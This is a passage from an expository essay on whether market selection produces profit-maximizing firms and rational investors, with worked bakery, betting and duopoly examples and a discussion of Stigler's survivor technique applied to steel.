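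Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, criticized Alchian's argument in 1952. She thought comparisons with biology could enliven a dull explanation but couldn't explain firms, because firms differ too much from organisms in that they act on purpose. She argued that if nobody wants to make money, we can't assume competition will eliminate all but the best-adapted firms. The $2.00 baker has no reason to expand or cut prices except to earn more. She also thought that treating innovations as chance mutations left them unexplained.

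Penrose's more serious objection concerned the environment. Firms that face uncertainty often try to reduce it by changing the conditions that cause it. Two bakeries might agree on a price, or one might buy the only flour mill in the county. To predict which firms will survive a change in conditions, an economist would have to know how all the firms will react, how others will react to those reactions, and so on. Penrose thought economists knew very little about this, so they could not use today's conditions of survival to predict which firms would be left in the end.

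In 1953 Alchian replied to Penrose that his theory did not depend on biology. In her rejoinder she quoted his earlier claim that the approach embodied the principles of biological evolution. Alchian had the better case on this point, since Lewontin's later conditions for selection don't mention genes or organisms. By the end of his account he had also brought purpose back in. But his reply doesn't address firms that change their own surroundings. This problem probably matters little for a wheat farmer among thousands, who can't move the price of wheat, and a great deal for a company that buys half the wheat. Enke's restriction to firms in active competition helps only while those firms don't change the conditions they compete under.

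Penrose also objected to biological analogies on political grounds. She wrote that they surround the growth of firms with "an aura of 'naturalness'" and draw attention away from human decisions and public policy. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, connects this objection with her support for Owen Lattimore, a Johns Hopkins colleague whom Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of spying for the Soviet Union. In 1953 she became secretary of the fund for Lattimore's legal defence. Levallois doesn't claim that Penrose's politics determined her conclusions, and her arguments would be no weaker if they had.

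### What has to persist

Sidney Winter took Penrose's criticism seriously but still thought Alchian's idea had merit. Starting in 1964, he built the missing model and asked under what conditions selection would leave only profit maximizers.

One condition for survival to lead to profit maximization is retention, which fails if firms act at random each year. But even steady firms change what they do, so Winter distinguished an action from a rule of action. A shop that always adds 20 percent to what it paid for its goods changes its prices when its costs change, but it keeps the same rule. According to Tokumaru, Winter's rules also covered decisions about investment and research.

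The distinction between a firm's actions and the rule it uses to choose them shows a gap in Friedman's argument. A firm's profit depends on its actions, but the firm carries its rule into the next year. Two firms with different rules may take the same action today.

Suppose baking q loaves a day costs a bakery 100 + q²/100 dollars, including a normal return for the owner. If a loaf sells for $2, the best output is 100 loaves, which cost $200 and bring in $200. A bakery that makes 90 or 110 loses a dollar a day. One owner, Anna, works out the most profitable output each morning, while another, Ben, always bakes 100 loaves because his father did. At $2 a loaf they do exactly the same thing and both break even, so selection cannot favor one over the other. Winter used the term "selection equilibrium" for a situation in which all the remaining firms make zero profit. In his diagram of one, three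 rules survive, and only one of them is the maximizing rule.

If the price rises to $3, Anna bakes 150 loaves and makes $125 a day, while Ben still bakes 100 and makes $100. Suppose the town starts with equal numbers of Annas and Bens, and all of them put their profits into opening more bakeries of the same kind. If this makes the number of Anna bakeries grow by 12.5 percent a year and the number of Ben bakeries by 10 percent, the Annas would own nine-tenths of the bakeries after about 98 years. But the total number of bakeries doubles in about seven years, and the extra bread pushes the price back down. If the price is back at $2 by then, the Annas have about 54 percent of the bakeries, and the Bens break even and stay in business.

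So selection yields maximizers only if the conditions in which they do better than other firms last longer than selection takes. Winter doubted that one could count on this. If conditions change too quickly, it may also be hard to find any firm taking the most profitable action. Estimating how long selection takes in real industries requires data on firms.

For survival to lead to profit maximization, profitable firms also have to expand and unprofitable ones have to shrink. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* describes a case that shows why, though it offers the case in support of Alchian. The economist Richard Thaler and his colleague Cade Massey studied the draft in which American football teams choose new players, and concluded that teams do best to trade away first-round picks for more picks later. They explained this to the owner of the Washington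 team, who did the opposite to get the quarterback Robert Griffin III. The team had a string of losing seasons but did not disappear. Bad strategies can last for decades in the league because successful teams can't take over their rivals' places and the draft gives the worst teams the earliest picks.

Winter noted that a less viable kind of firm can dominate an industry if enough new ones keep entering. For example, a town will always have badly run cafés if new owners keep opening them at least as fast as others close.

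Alchian saw that selection acts only on what somebody has tried, so it can lead to profit maximization only if some firm already behaves in the profit-maximizing way. If every baker in a town were like Ben, each bakery would go on baking 100 loaves whatever the price.

Finally, growth must not remove the advantage that made firms successful. Winter considered an industry where no firm follows the maximizing rule but a few happen to take the most profitable action. As those firms grow, they may bid up the price of the inputs they use most, and may then no longer be the most profitable. This is a milder form of Penrose's point, since no firm has to change its environment on purpose. In some models, the maximizers even die out.

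Friedman's defenders can answer some of these objections by pointing to investors. A good firm doesn't have to grow slowly out of its own profits, because investors can finance it, and they can withhold money from a bad one. Blume and Easley accept that this would work if investors had correct expectations and could trade in complete markets, where people can insure against every possible outcome. Firms that failed to maximize profits would then never get funded. But this defense relies on rational investors to show that firms act rationally. Mistaken investors may keep bad firms going until their own money runs out, so the question becomes whether markets select for good investors.

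### Routines in place of genes

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave a fuller account of what persists. They described a company's routines, meaning the skills, procedures and rules of thumb it uses in business, as playing the part of genes. Routines govern daily operations, investment in buildings and machines, and how the company changes its routines. They argued that even big strategic decisions mostly follow rules of thumb.

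They also explained where new variants come from. In their models, a firm doesn't change its techniques while it earns an acceptable return. If its return falls below the target, it searches, either by trying techniques close to its own or by looking at what other firms do, and it adopts a new technique only if it looks more profitable. This follows Herbert Simon, who held that organisms "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough, and don't generally optimize.

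Suppose every bakery in a town is content with a return of 8 percent and earns 10, so none of them looks for a better oven. If a supermarket then undercuts them and returns fall to 5 percent, they all start looking. Competition therefore produces some of the improvement Enke expected, and faster than closures alone could. But the search stops when returns are back above 8 percent, even if a better oven exists.

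This addresses Penrose's complaint that biological theories leave no room for purpose, since people search deliberately, although nobody can predict what they will find. It also differs from genetic inheritance, because a company can change a routine during its life and pass on the change. Late in life, Penrose named both men among the economists whose evolutionary work she admired.

Tokumaru explains one reason routines are copied less faithfully than genes. Observers can see what a company does, but not the rule behind it. A shop that cuts its prices every January may be following the rule "cut prices when sales are slow" or the rule "cut prices when the shop opposite does". A competitor who copies the January sale has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, it will act differently from the original shop in a slow July when the shop opposite hasn't cut its prices.

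Winter added in 1991 that firms succeed or fail as wholes. A very good solution to one problem can make up for blunders elsewhere, which then spread with it. A restaurant chain with an excellent recipe and a terrible booking system may expand to fifty towns and use the same booking system in all of them.

Routines support the retention step of the selection argument, because a company's methods usually last long enough for competition to act on them. But they also weaken the case for the stronger thesis. A method that persists through habit, like Ben's hundred loaves, suits the conditions under which it arose, while a maximizer has to change output whenever prices change. Anna's rule shows that a routine can be both lasting and maximizing, but such rules need information and calculation, which Alchian thought firms lacked.

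Nelson and Winter did confirm Enke's claim under restricted conditions. In their model, as Blume and Easley describe it, prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms grow out of retained earnings. The same kind of firm is therefore always the fittest, and in the long run the industry looks as if every firm maximized profit. Nelson and Winter warned, however, that the ranking of rules by profitability may change when market conditions do, a possibility the model excludes by assuming fixed prices.

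### Predictions about direction

Some economists think it matters little whether survival leads to profit maximization. Tokumaru reports Paul Krugman's argument that maximization is a useful fiction for organizing one's thoughts, and that evolutionary biologists rely on the same fiction. This is a fair defence of maximization as a first approximation, but whether the approximation is good enough depends on what an economist wants to predict.

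Selection predicts the direction of change well. One such prediction is Alchian's example of the wage rise, which, as the Fraser Institute rightly says, doesn't require any firm to maximize profits. When the price of bread goes up, Anna bakes more at once, and Ben's profits let him open another shop. Shoppers who choose at random buy less of what has become more expensive. All of this follows because buyers can't spend more than they have and firms can't lose money forever.

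The as-if theory is less reliable about amounts. If Anna ran every bakery, a price rise from $2 to $3 would immediately raise output by 50 percent. If Ben ran half of them, output would immediately rise by 25 percent. Random shoppers cut their purchases just enough to keep their total spending unchanged, so a 10 percent price rise reduces the quantity they buy by about 9 percent, whether the good is insulin or chewing gum. Economists want figures for particular goods, such as Peck's example of a 6 percent fall in cigarette purchases after such a rise. They have to measure these figures, because they can't derive them from the random model or from survival.

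Survival is weakest as evidence that an arrangement is the best available, yet economists have relied on it heavily for that claim. Oliver Williamson explained why companies make some things themselves and buy others by arguing that competition favours whichever form has the lower costs of making and enforcing deals. He expected this sorting to take five to ten years, and conceded that inferior forms may last where selection is weak. Tokumaru replies by comparing two firms, one that has higher costs of this kind but is better at improving its methods, and another that has lower costs but improves slowly. Williamson's argument does not show that the firm with lower costs will survive.

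## What survival in a market rewards

Alchian, Enke and Friedman all held that selection favours profit, though they disagreed about how much profit a firm needs. In later economists' formal models, the firms and investors that come to dominate the market often don't have the highest expected profit.

### The replicator equation

The standard equation for selection, which economists borrowed from biology, is the replicator equation:

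dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

Here xᵢ is type i's market share, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share is changing. Type i's fitness fᵢ is the growth rate of its sales. The average fitness f̄ weights each type by its share.

In the earlier example, an industry is split evenly between method A, whose firms grow 10 percent a year, and method B, whose firms grow 5 percent. Average growth is 7.5 percent, so A's share grows at 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.075), or 1.25 percentage points a year. B's firms also grow, but their share falls because they grow more slowly than the average. Once A has 91 percent of the market, average growth is about 9.5 percent, and A gains only 0.4 points a year.

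Because xᵢ multiplies the bracket, how fast a type gains share depends on the share it already has. If method A starts with 1 percent of the market, it needs about 92 years to reach half, even though its firms grow twice as fast as the others. A method that nobody uses stays at zero, which is Alchian's point about the better oven that nobody has built.

The equation does not specify what determines fitness. A bakery's growth usually depends on how many similar bakeries there are, and in that case the average growth rate can fall as selection proceeds. If each type's growth rate were fixed, the average could only rise as the faster types gained share, and selection would look like a search for the fastest possible growth.

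The equation also applies to some financial markets. Norman, an Oxford economist, shows that it describes each person's share of total consumption under certain conditions, including that people's satisfaction depends on the logarithm of what they consume.

### Average profit and typical growth

Suppose a firm can bet repeatedly at even odds, with a 0.6 probability of winning each time. If it stakes a fraction s of its money each round, its expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2s per round. To maximize expected wealth, it should therefore stake everything every time, which multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per round, or about 38 over 20 rounds.

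A firm that stakes all its money in every round survives only if it wins every time. If its chance of winning each round is 60 percent, its chance of winning 20 in a row is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004 percent. The average final wealth is high because about one firm in 27,000 ends up with a million times its original money, while the others end up with nothing.

Wins and losses multiply, so a gain of 40 percent followed by a loss of 40 percent leaves a firm with only 84 percent of its money. The growth rate that a firm can expect to see over many rounds is therefore the average of the logarithm:

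g(s) = 0.6 ln(1 + s) + 0.4 ln(1 − s)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + s) = 0.4/(1 − s), which gives s = 0.2. A firm that stakes 20 percent grows by about 2 percent a round. This way of betting is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. The table gives the results for a firm that starts with $100 and plays 20 rounds. The typical result is the median, in which the firm wins 12 rounds and loses 8.

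| Share staked each round | Average wealth after 20 rounds | Typical wealth after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $149 | $135 |
| 20% | $219 | $150 |
| 40% | $466 | $95 |
| 100% | $3,834 | $0 |

A firm that stakes 40 percent does much better than the Kelly firm on average, but typically loses money.

The all-in strategy dies out faster when the people who use it share the same luck. If a million gamblers start with $1 each, stake everything and bet on separate coins, about 37 of them are left after 20 rounds, with just over $1 million each. Together they have about $38 million, while a million Kelly gamblers have about $2.2 million in total. The all-in gamblers therefore hold most of the money, although nearly all of them are ruined. By round 30 there is only about a one in five chance that any of them is left. If they all bet on the same coin, like farms that depend on the same rainfall,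 they have almost certainly all lost everything by round 20.

The odds in this example stay the same however much people bet, but in an asset market they depend on what everyone else buys. Blume and Easley studied such a market in 1992, with contracts that each pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. They found that selection among investors depends on the expected growth rate of each one's share of total wealth. If one investor's rule gives a higher rate than anyone else's, that investor eventually owns everything, and prices end up where they would be if nobody else were trading.

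Suppose it rains on 60 percent of days, at random, and two investors have $50 each. Every day they spend all their money on 100 contracts that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and 100 that pay $1 if it doesn't. The first investor knows the true chance and puts 60 percent of her money on rain. The second thinks the chance is 80 percent and puts 80 percent on rain. Together they spend $70 on rain contracts and $30 on dry-weather contracts, so the contracts cost 70 cents and 30 cents. If it rains, the first investor has $43 and the second has $57. If it stays dry, the first has $67 and the second has $33.

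The second investor will probably be ahead after one day. But each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's by 0.75, and each dry day doubles it. After 50 days, 30 of them rainy, the first investor has 187 times as much as the second. Rain contracts then cost very nearly 60 cents, matching the true 60% chance of rain.

A third investor has a few dollars and also knows that the chance of rain is 60 percent, but she cares only about her average return. On the first day, a dry contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 with probability 0.4, so she puts all her money into dry contracts and expects to make 33 percent. She has a 60 percent chance of losing everything that night. Economists would usually call her rational, since she knows the odds and does what is best by her own preferences. But she will almost certainly be out of the market long before the second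 investor, who is wrong about the weather. Blume and Easley found more generally that investors who follow rules no rational person would use can drive out rational investors.

### When accurate beliefs win

The first investor in this example had correct beliefs and also divided her money in the way that makes wealth grow fastest. Later theorems show that correct beliefs can be enough to survive. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that among equally patient investors, if some have correct expectations, only they survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, extended this to a wide range of economies with complete markets, where people can insure against every outcome. In these economies, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

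Someone who thinks it rains on 80 percent of days regards a future in which it rains on 60 percent of days, year after year, as impossible. They are willing to sell everything they would own in that future in return for more in the futures they expect. Someone who thinks it rains on 60 percent of days is willing to make the opposite trade, and in complete markets the two can effectively do this. If it then rains on 60 percent of days, the person who expected 80 percent has already sold everything they would have owned.

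The theorems assume that people fear having nothing so much that they set some wealth aside for every future they think possible. The investor who bet everything on a dry day didn't do this, so she is not a counterexample.

Patience matters as well as accuracy. A person's discount factor is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one, so somebody with a factor of 0.98 values consumption tomorrow at 98 percent of consumption today. In the simplest case, where each day's weather is independent, a person's chances of long-run survival depend on an index:

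survival index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

A person who thinks that the chance of rain is q has an error of 0.6 ln(0.6/q) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − q)), which is zero if q is 0.6. An investor who thinks that the chance is 65 percent has an error of about 0.005, and if his discount factor is 0.99, his index is about −0.015. An investor with perfectly accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.98 has an index of about −0.020. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually loses everything, so the investor with accurate beliefs is the one who vanishes. Blume and Easley showed in later work that having the highest index is necessary for survival but not always sufficient.

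Selection also favours some ways of learning the true chances over others. Blume and Easley found that, all else being equal, it favours people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as long as they didn't rule out the truth at the start. Among these, it favours those with fewer things to estimate. If today's weather doesn't depend on yesterday's, an investor who has to learn only how often it rains will beat one who also allows for the possibility that it does.

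These results fail when markets are incomplete. Suppose nobody sells contracts on the weather and the only way to save is to buy shares in an umbrella company. Investors who are too optimistic about rain push up the share price. Accurate investors see that the shares are a poor buy, so they spend more now and save less. This is their best choice, but it shrinks their wealth, and after a few decades the optimists own the company. Sandroni pointed out that even in incomplete markets, selection favours people who combine accurate beliefs with logarithmic preferences, which lead to the Kelly rule.

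Accuracy can also cost money. Blume and Easley describe a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which some traders pay for information and others don't, and the uninformed traders never disappear from the market.

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models "noise traders", who misjudge how variable the returns on an asset are. It found that they can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one, although they take too much risk and spend more than rational investors do. The bet at even odds shows how this can happen. A cautious person who knows that the chance of winning is 60 percent might stake only 10 percent of her money, because she dislikes risk more than a Kelly gambler does. Someone with the same dislike of risk who wrongly believes that the chance is 69 percent would stake 20 percent, which is the Kelly stake. After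 500 rounds he is typically about thirteen times as rich as she is, because his overconfidence offsets his caution. Too much overconfidence would ruin him, since a gambler who stakes half of his money each round typically loses about 3 percent of it a round.

Blume and Easley object that in this model the noise traders' purchases don't affect prices, so they aren't really trading with the rational investors. If they were, the price would come to reflect their mistake as they grew richer, and the rational investors could profit from it. This is a good reason to doubt that noise traders would take over a whole market, but it is a weaker objection when there are too few of them to move prices.

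For firms, the case for selection is weaker when prices can change. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley 2002), firms fund their growth from their own earnings, and prices depend on which firms have the capital. If the industry settles down, only profit maximizers are left. But it may never settle down, because the growth of one kind of firm changes prices and so changes which kind is most profitable. Inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way.

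### Firms that pay too much to last

Friedman thought that firms that maximize expected returns would prosper, but that may depend on who receives the returns. A firm's owners get only what it pays out, and it can't use that money to get through bad years.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled a firm with a cash reserve. Its earnings vary randomly around an average, and it fails when the reserve runs out. They defined profit as the expected total of the firm's payouts, with later payments discounted. They rejected the more obvious definition, expected earnings, because a firm could maximize those without ever paying its investors.

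A firm that maximizes profit in this sense pays out nothing while its reserve is below a certain level, and pays out everything above it. A dollar kept in the firm reduces the risk of failure but delays a payment to the owners. The first few dollars of reserve are worth keeping because the firm is close to ruin without them. As the reserve grows, each extra dollar adds less protection, and eventually the owners would rather have it now.

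Suppose the firm earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and the interest rate is 10 percent. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, it should keep a reserve of up to about $574,000. If it starts with that amount, its future payouts are worth $1 million today, the most that any policy can achieve. But because the reserve never goes above $574,000, a long enough run of losses is certain to wipe it out eventually, and the firm fails after about 28 years on average.

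Now suppose that the owner instead pays out a steady $80,000 a year, whatever happens. The chance that such a firm never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/v)

where m is average earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is the starting reserve and v is the variance of earnings. With the same $574,000 to start with, the chance is about 44 percent. In lucky firms the reserve keeps growing, so that a run of losses that would have ruined the firm in its fifth year hardly matters in its fiftieth. The payouts are worth about $639,000 today, far less than $1 million but still more than the investors put in.

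The steady firm can therefore find investors, unless they can all earn more elsewhere. Dutta and Radner argue that they usually can't, because firms differ in how productive they are. Only the least productive funded firms have to maximize profit to match the market return, and a more productive firm can pay investors that return without doing so. If new firms enter every year and some of them have a chance of lasting forever, the ones that last accumulate, while each year's profit maximizers eventually fail. After a long time, practically none of the surviving firms maximize profit.

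Dutta and Radner found that the traditional argument holds in one case, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, so that no investor would settle for less. It fails if there is even a short delay in copying. Takeovers might also stop a firm from building up more cash than its shareholders want, but they are expensive, and Dutta and Radner expect them to limit such hoarding without ending it. They also accept that if profit meant earnings, as it does for Nelson and Winter, a rational version of their model would select profit maximizers.

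The weakest part of the argument is that it counts firms rather than wealth. In the model, the mix of new firms is the same every year, so a firm that has paid its owners a fortune has no more successors than one that has paid them nothing. In real life the owners could use the money to start more firms like the first, and profit maximizers might then spread even though each of their firms eventually dies. Counting wealth can give a different answer from counting firms even within one model. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive become the great majority, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

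### Being ahead and being rich

In the cases so far, firms and investors have affected one another only through prices that each took as given. When there are only a few firms, each can deliberately change what its rivals earn. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors*, showed that a firm can then improve its chances of outlasting its rivals by making less money.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is the total amount they sell. If each sells 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, because a firm whose rival sells 1/3 earns q(2/3 − q) from selling q, which is highest when q is 1/3.

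If one firm raises its output to 1/2, the total is 5/6 and the price falls to 1/6. That firm now earns 1/12 and its rival earns 1/18. The first firm has given up a quarter of its profit, but its rival has lost half. If the firm that does worse closes, or if investors put their money into the one that does better, the firm that raised its output has improved its position despite earning less. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful", a term biologists use for harming oneself in order to harm others more, which does not imply that the firm feels any spite.

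The difference between the two firms' profits is (q₁ − q₂)(1 − Q), so as long as the price is above zero, the firm that sells more earns more. If each firm copies whichever of them earned more last year and occasionally tries something new, output will rise until the price falls to cost. In this example, each firm then sells 1/2 and earns nothing. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved that any number of firms behaving this way will, in the long run, all choose the output that would maximize profit for a firm with no influence on the price.

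Each firm earned 1/9 before selection began and earns nothing afterwards, because the firms copied the more profitable one at every step. Customers benefit from the low price, and someone who saw only that price might wrongly think that each firm was maximizing its profit in a competitive industry.

*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008) proves that the result fails if the firms' fixed costs differ even slightly, but it also reports an experiment in which people behaved much as the result predicts. Suppose both firms are selling 1/2, but the first has fixed costs that are lower by 0.01. If it tries selling 0.49, the price rises to 0.01, and it takes in 0.0049 while its rival takes in 0.005. The first firm still makes more profit because of its lower fixed costs, so the second firm copies its output. Output can now drift down as well as up, and in the long run the industry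 spends some of its time at every output level at which the two firms produce the same amount.

Schaffer's point also depends on whom a firm is competing with. If the two firms are the only bakeries in an isolated town, each only has to earn more than the other. If they are one pair among a thousand similar pairs, and investors choose among all two thousand firms, the spiteful firm loses out because it earns 1/12 when most others earn 1/9. Fitness in the replicator equation is always relative to an average, and the boundaries of the market determine which firms go into that average.

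### Selection among preferences

The rival in this example kept selling 1/3 after the first firm expanded. A profit-maximizing rival that expected the first firm to go on selling 1/2 would have cut back to 1/4. The price would then be 1/4, and the first firm would earn 1/8, more than the 1/9 it started with. So a reputation for selling too much can raise a firm's profit in absolute terms, if its rival believes it and cuts back.

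Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed how general this is. They modeled a population of players who each maximize something, though not necessarily their own true payoff. A player might also care about the rival's payoff or about status, or might overestimate the returns to their own effort. Players act on these preferences, and the ones with the highest true payoffs become more common. In almost every game of the kind they considered, the population does not end up consisting of players who simply maximize their true payoffs.

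A slight bias makes a player act a little differently from what would be best against an unchanging opponent, and it also changes how the opponent acts. Small mistakes near the best action barely lower the player's payoff, just as walking a few steps from the top of a smooth hill hardly changes one's height. The effect of the opponent's reaction need not be that small, so a slight bias in one direction or the other will nearly always benefit the player.

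For example, suppose the manager of the first of the two firms is overconfident and thinks each unit will sell for 0.1 more than it really will. If the rival kept selling 1/3, the manager would sell 0.383 and earn 0.109, slightly less than the 0.111 an unbiased manager would earn. But a rival that knows about the bias expects the first firm to sell a lot, so it cuts back. The first firm then sells 0.4, the rival sells 0.3, and the price is 0.3, so the overconfident manager earns 0.12 and the rival earns 0.09.

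Since overconfidence pays, it spreads. Heifetz and colleagues worked out where it stops for two firms whose products are partial substitutes. If the price that a firm gets is a − x − by, where x is its own output and y is its rival's, the bias settles at

b²a/(4 + 2b − b²)

The bias is zero only if b is zero, meaning neither firm affects the other. As the products become nearly identical (b close to 1, with a equal to 1), the bias approaches 1/5. Each firm then sells about 2/5 and earns about 0.08. The first overconfident manager earns more than an unbiased one would, but once every manager is overconfident, they all earn less than if none were. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), gives conditions for where preferences settle in other games.

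The theorem allows selection to favor spite in some games and altruism in others. In a game where a little spite raises a player's payoff, a little altruism generally lowers it. The theorem also implies that an owner can usually gain by hiring a manager whose preferences differ from the owner's, as long as rivals know about the difference.

The main theorem's weak point is its assumption that players know one another's preferences, or at least end up acting as if they did. Heifetz and colleagues cite several other models in which preferences are completely hidden and maximizing one's own payoff is stable, because a bias that nobody can see can't change what anybody else does. They have no general theorem for the intermediate case, where players see one another's preferences imperfectly, but the bias survives in their example with two firms. Real competitors are probably in this intermediate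 case, since a company can't observe a rival's preferences directly but can look at how the rival pays its managers and what it did in the last price war.

The theorem also covers only games in which players can adjust their actions by small amounts. A firm choosing whether to enter a market can't shift its action slightly, so the argument about small mistakes doesn't apply to it.

The same two firms, with the same customers and costs, end up in very different places depending on what selection works on:

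| How the two firms behave | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree to share a monopoly | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Each maximizes its own profit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Selection among preferences that both can see | about 2/5 | about 1/5 | about 0.08 |
| Each copies whichever firm earned more | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

"Profit" can refer to several selection criteria, including average return, long-run growth, payments to owners and the lead over a rival. The differences are easy to overlook because in some markets they hardly matter. A wheat farmer with good insurance faces little risk of ruin and can't affect what other farmers earn, so the plan with the highest average return is also close to the one that makes his farm grow fastest and keeps him ahead of his neighbours. If an airline has one competitor on its main route, volatile fuel costs and owners who want their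 dividends now, the best number of flights may be different under each criterion.

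## Reading efficiency off survival: Stigler's test and the evidence on firms

Models disagree about which firms competition should favour, so an economist might prefer to look at which firms it has favoured in practice. Stigler (1958) took this approach in *The Economies of Scale* to measure how large a firm has to be to produce cheaply. He distrusted the usual methods because company accounts depend on how each firm values its own assets, and engineers can estimate the cost of running a furnace but not the cost of running a sales force or a board of directors.

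Stigler's "survivor technique" needs only market shares. It sorts an industry's firms into size classes and compares each class's share of the industry's output at different dates. Stigler called a class relatively inefficient if its share fell, and more inefficient the faster it fell.

### Steel, 1930 to 1951

Stigler's main example was the American steel industry. He measured each company by its share of the country's capacity for making steel ingots, and these are his figures for the percentage of capacity in each class:

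| Size of company (share of national capacity) | 1930 | 1938 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 7.16 | 6.11 | 4.65 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 5.94 | 5.08 | 5.37 |
| 1% to 2.5% | 13.17 | 8.30 | 9.07 |
| 2.5% to 5% | 10.64 | 16.59 | 22.21 |
| 5% to 10% | 11.18 | 14.03 | 8.12 |
| 10% to 25% | 13.24 | 13.99 | 16.10 |
| 25% and over | 38.67 | 35.91 | 34.50 |

The combined share of steel companies that each had less than 2.5 percent of industry capacity fell from about 26 percent to 19 percent. U.S. Steel, the only company in the top size class, also lost share. The share held by the companies in between rose from 35 percent to 46 percent. Stigler concluded that very small steel companies had much higher costs, that U.S. Steel was somewhat too big, and that companies with 2.5 to 25 percent of capacity were about equally efficient.

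The middle of the table is less reliable than it looks. In 1938 the class from 5 to 10 percent must have contained two companies, because its combined share was more than the 10 percent one company could hold and less than the 15 percent three would need. In 1951 it contained only one. Its share fell by 5.9 points while the share of the class just below rose by 5.6, so one company probably dropped below 5 percent and moved into the lower class. The growth of the 2.5 to 5 percent class after 1938 would then come mostly from a larger company that was shrinking. Stigler's conclusion about the whole middle range still holds because he pooled the classes, but the finer divisions are weak evidence.

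Stigler then estimated the best company size in 48 manufacturing industries, which was about $828 million of assets for car makers and $59 million for bakery companies. Saving (1961), in *Estimation of Optimum Size of Plant by the Survivor Technique*, applied the method to single plants in 89 American industries. The technique took little work, and its results sometimes agreed with those of more laborious methods. Robert Rogers, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, tried it on steel mills that made over a million tons a year. He found the results consistent with an engineering estimate that a mill needs to make about 6 million tons a year to reach the lowest cost.

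Other measures gave a different picture. In *Profitability and Size of Firm* (1963), Herman Stekler compared the returns that profitable American manufacturers earned on their assets in 1949. The smallest earned 37 percent more per dollar of assets than the largest, which suggests that small firms are more efficient. But Stekler left out firms that made losses, so if small firms lose money more often, his comparison overstates their advantage. Stigler's test avoids this problem because a size class with many failing firms loses market share even if its other firms earn high returns.

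### What a rising share can mean

Stigler counted a firm size as efficient if firms of that size cope with every problem their owners actually face, including strikes, regulation and unstable foreign markets. He acknowledged that such firms might survive because of monopoly power, bad labour practices or favourable laws, and that his technique therefore could not find the best size for society.

U.S. Steel shows why this concession matters. When J. P. Morgan's bankers formed the company in 1901, it controlled about 60 percent of the country's steel capacity. Such a dominant company can keep its price high and make a great deal of money while smaller rivals, selling at the same high price, expand and take its customers. Stigler argued in a later paper, *The Dominant Firm and the Inverted Umbrella* (1965), that the founders had formed U.S. Steel to gain monopoly power and that its investors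 had done well. So a falling share can result from a profitable policy, and the survivor technique would still count it as inefficiency.

William Shepherd made this kind of objection in *What Does the Survivor Technique Show about Economies of Scale?* (1967), arguing that a size class's share of output reflects everything that helps its firms survive, so a change in share can't isolate the effect of size on costs. He also thought the results too erratic to trust, since in many industries they did not identify a single best size. This could happen if industrial bakeries and tiny artisan bakeries both grew while medium-sized ones closed. The technique would then give two best sizes with a bad one between them, even though the two kinds of bakery sell different bread to different people.

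*Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973), which applied the technique to British plants, accepted that its idea of efficiency is wider than the one in the theory of the firm. The economic historian Jeremy Atack went further, writing that even when the technique's assumptions hold, it gives "only descriptive estimates of optimality".

Another difficulty is that chance can change firms' shares of output. Economists have long compared firms' growth with Gibrat's law, which holds that a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. Giordano (2003), in *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale*, distinguishes survivor analysis from the study of this law, but both matter when an economist interprets a table of shares. Suppose a thousand firms start out the same size, and each year a coin toss for each firm determines whether it grows by 25 percent or shrinks by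 20 percent. Size affects neither efficiency nor growth. After ten years, about 17 percent of the firms have more than doubled, and they account for 41 percent of the industry's output. Firms at their original size account for 19 percent, down from 100 percent. Someone who applied the survivor technique would conclude that large firms are efficient and that the original size is inefficient.

Real industries don't start with identical firms, so the drift would usually be smaller. Drift is still the reason to want data from more than two dates and some idea of how much the shares would move if size made no difference.

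It is also puzzling that firm sizes stay so varied if competition sorts them. *Diseconomies of Scale*, a paper from the consultancy Tellusant, points out that if each industry had a best firm size, a growing economy should contain more and more firms of that size. It cites the economist Robert Lucas, who observed in 1978 that when demand changes, firms mostly change size instead. A defender of Stigler could answer that the best size rises as markets grow, or that many sizes are equally good, as Stigler himself found for steel. Both answers are plausible, but if the best size can change at any time and can be almost any size, the theory rules out very few patterns.

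### The charge of circularity

Stigler's definition also makes it circular to explain survival by efficiency. If the evidence that a firm copes with its problems is that firms like it keep their market share, then saying that small steel companies lost ground because they were inefficient only repeats that they lost ground.

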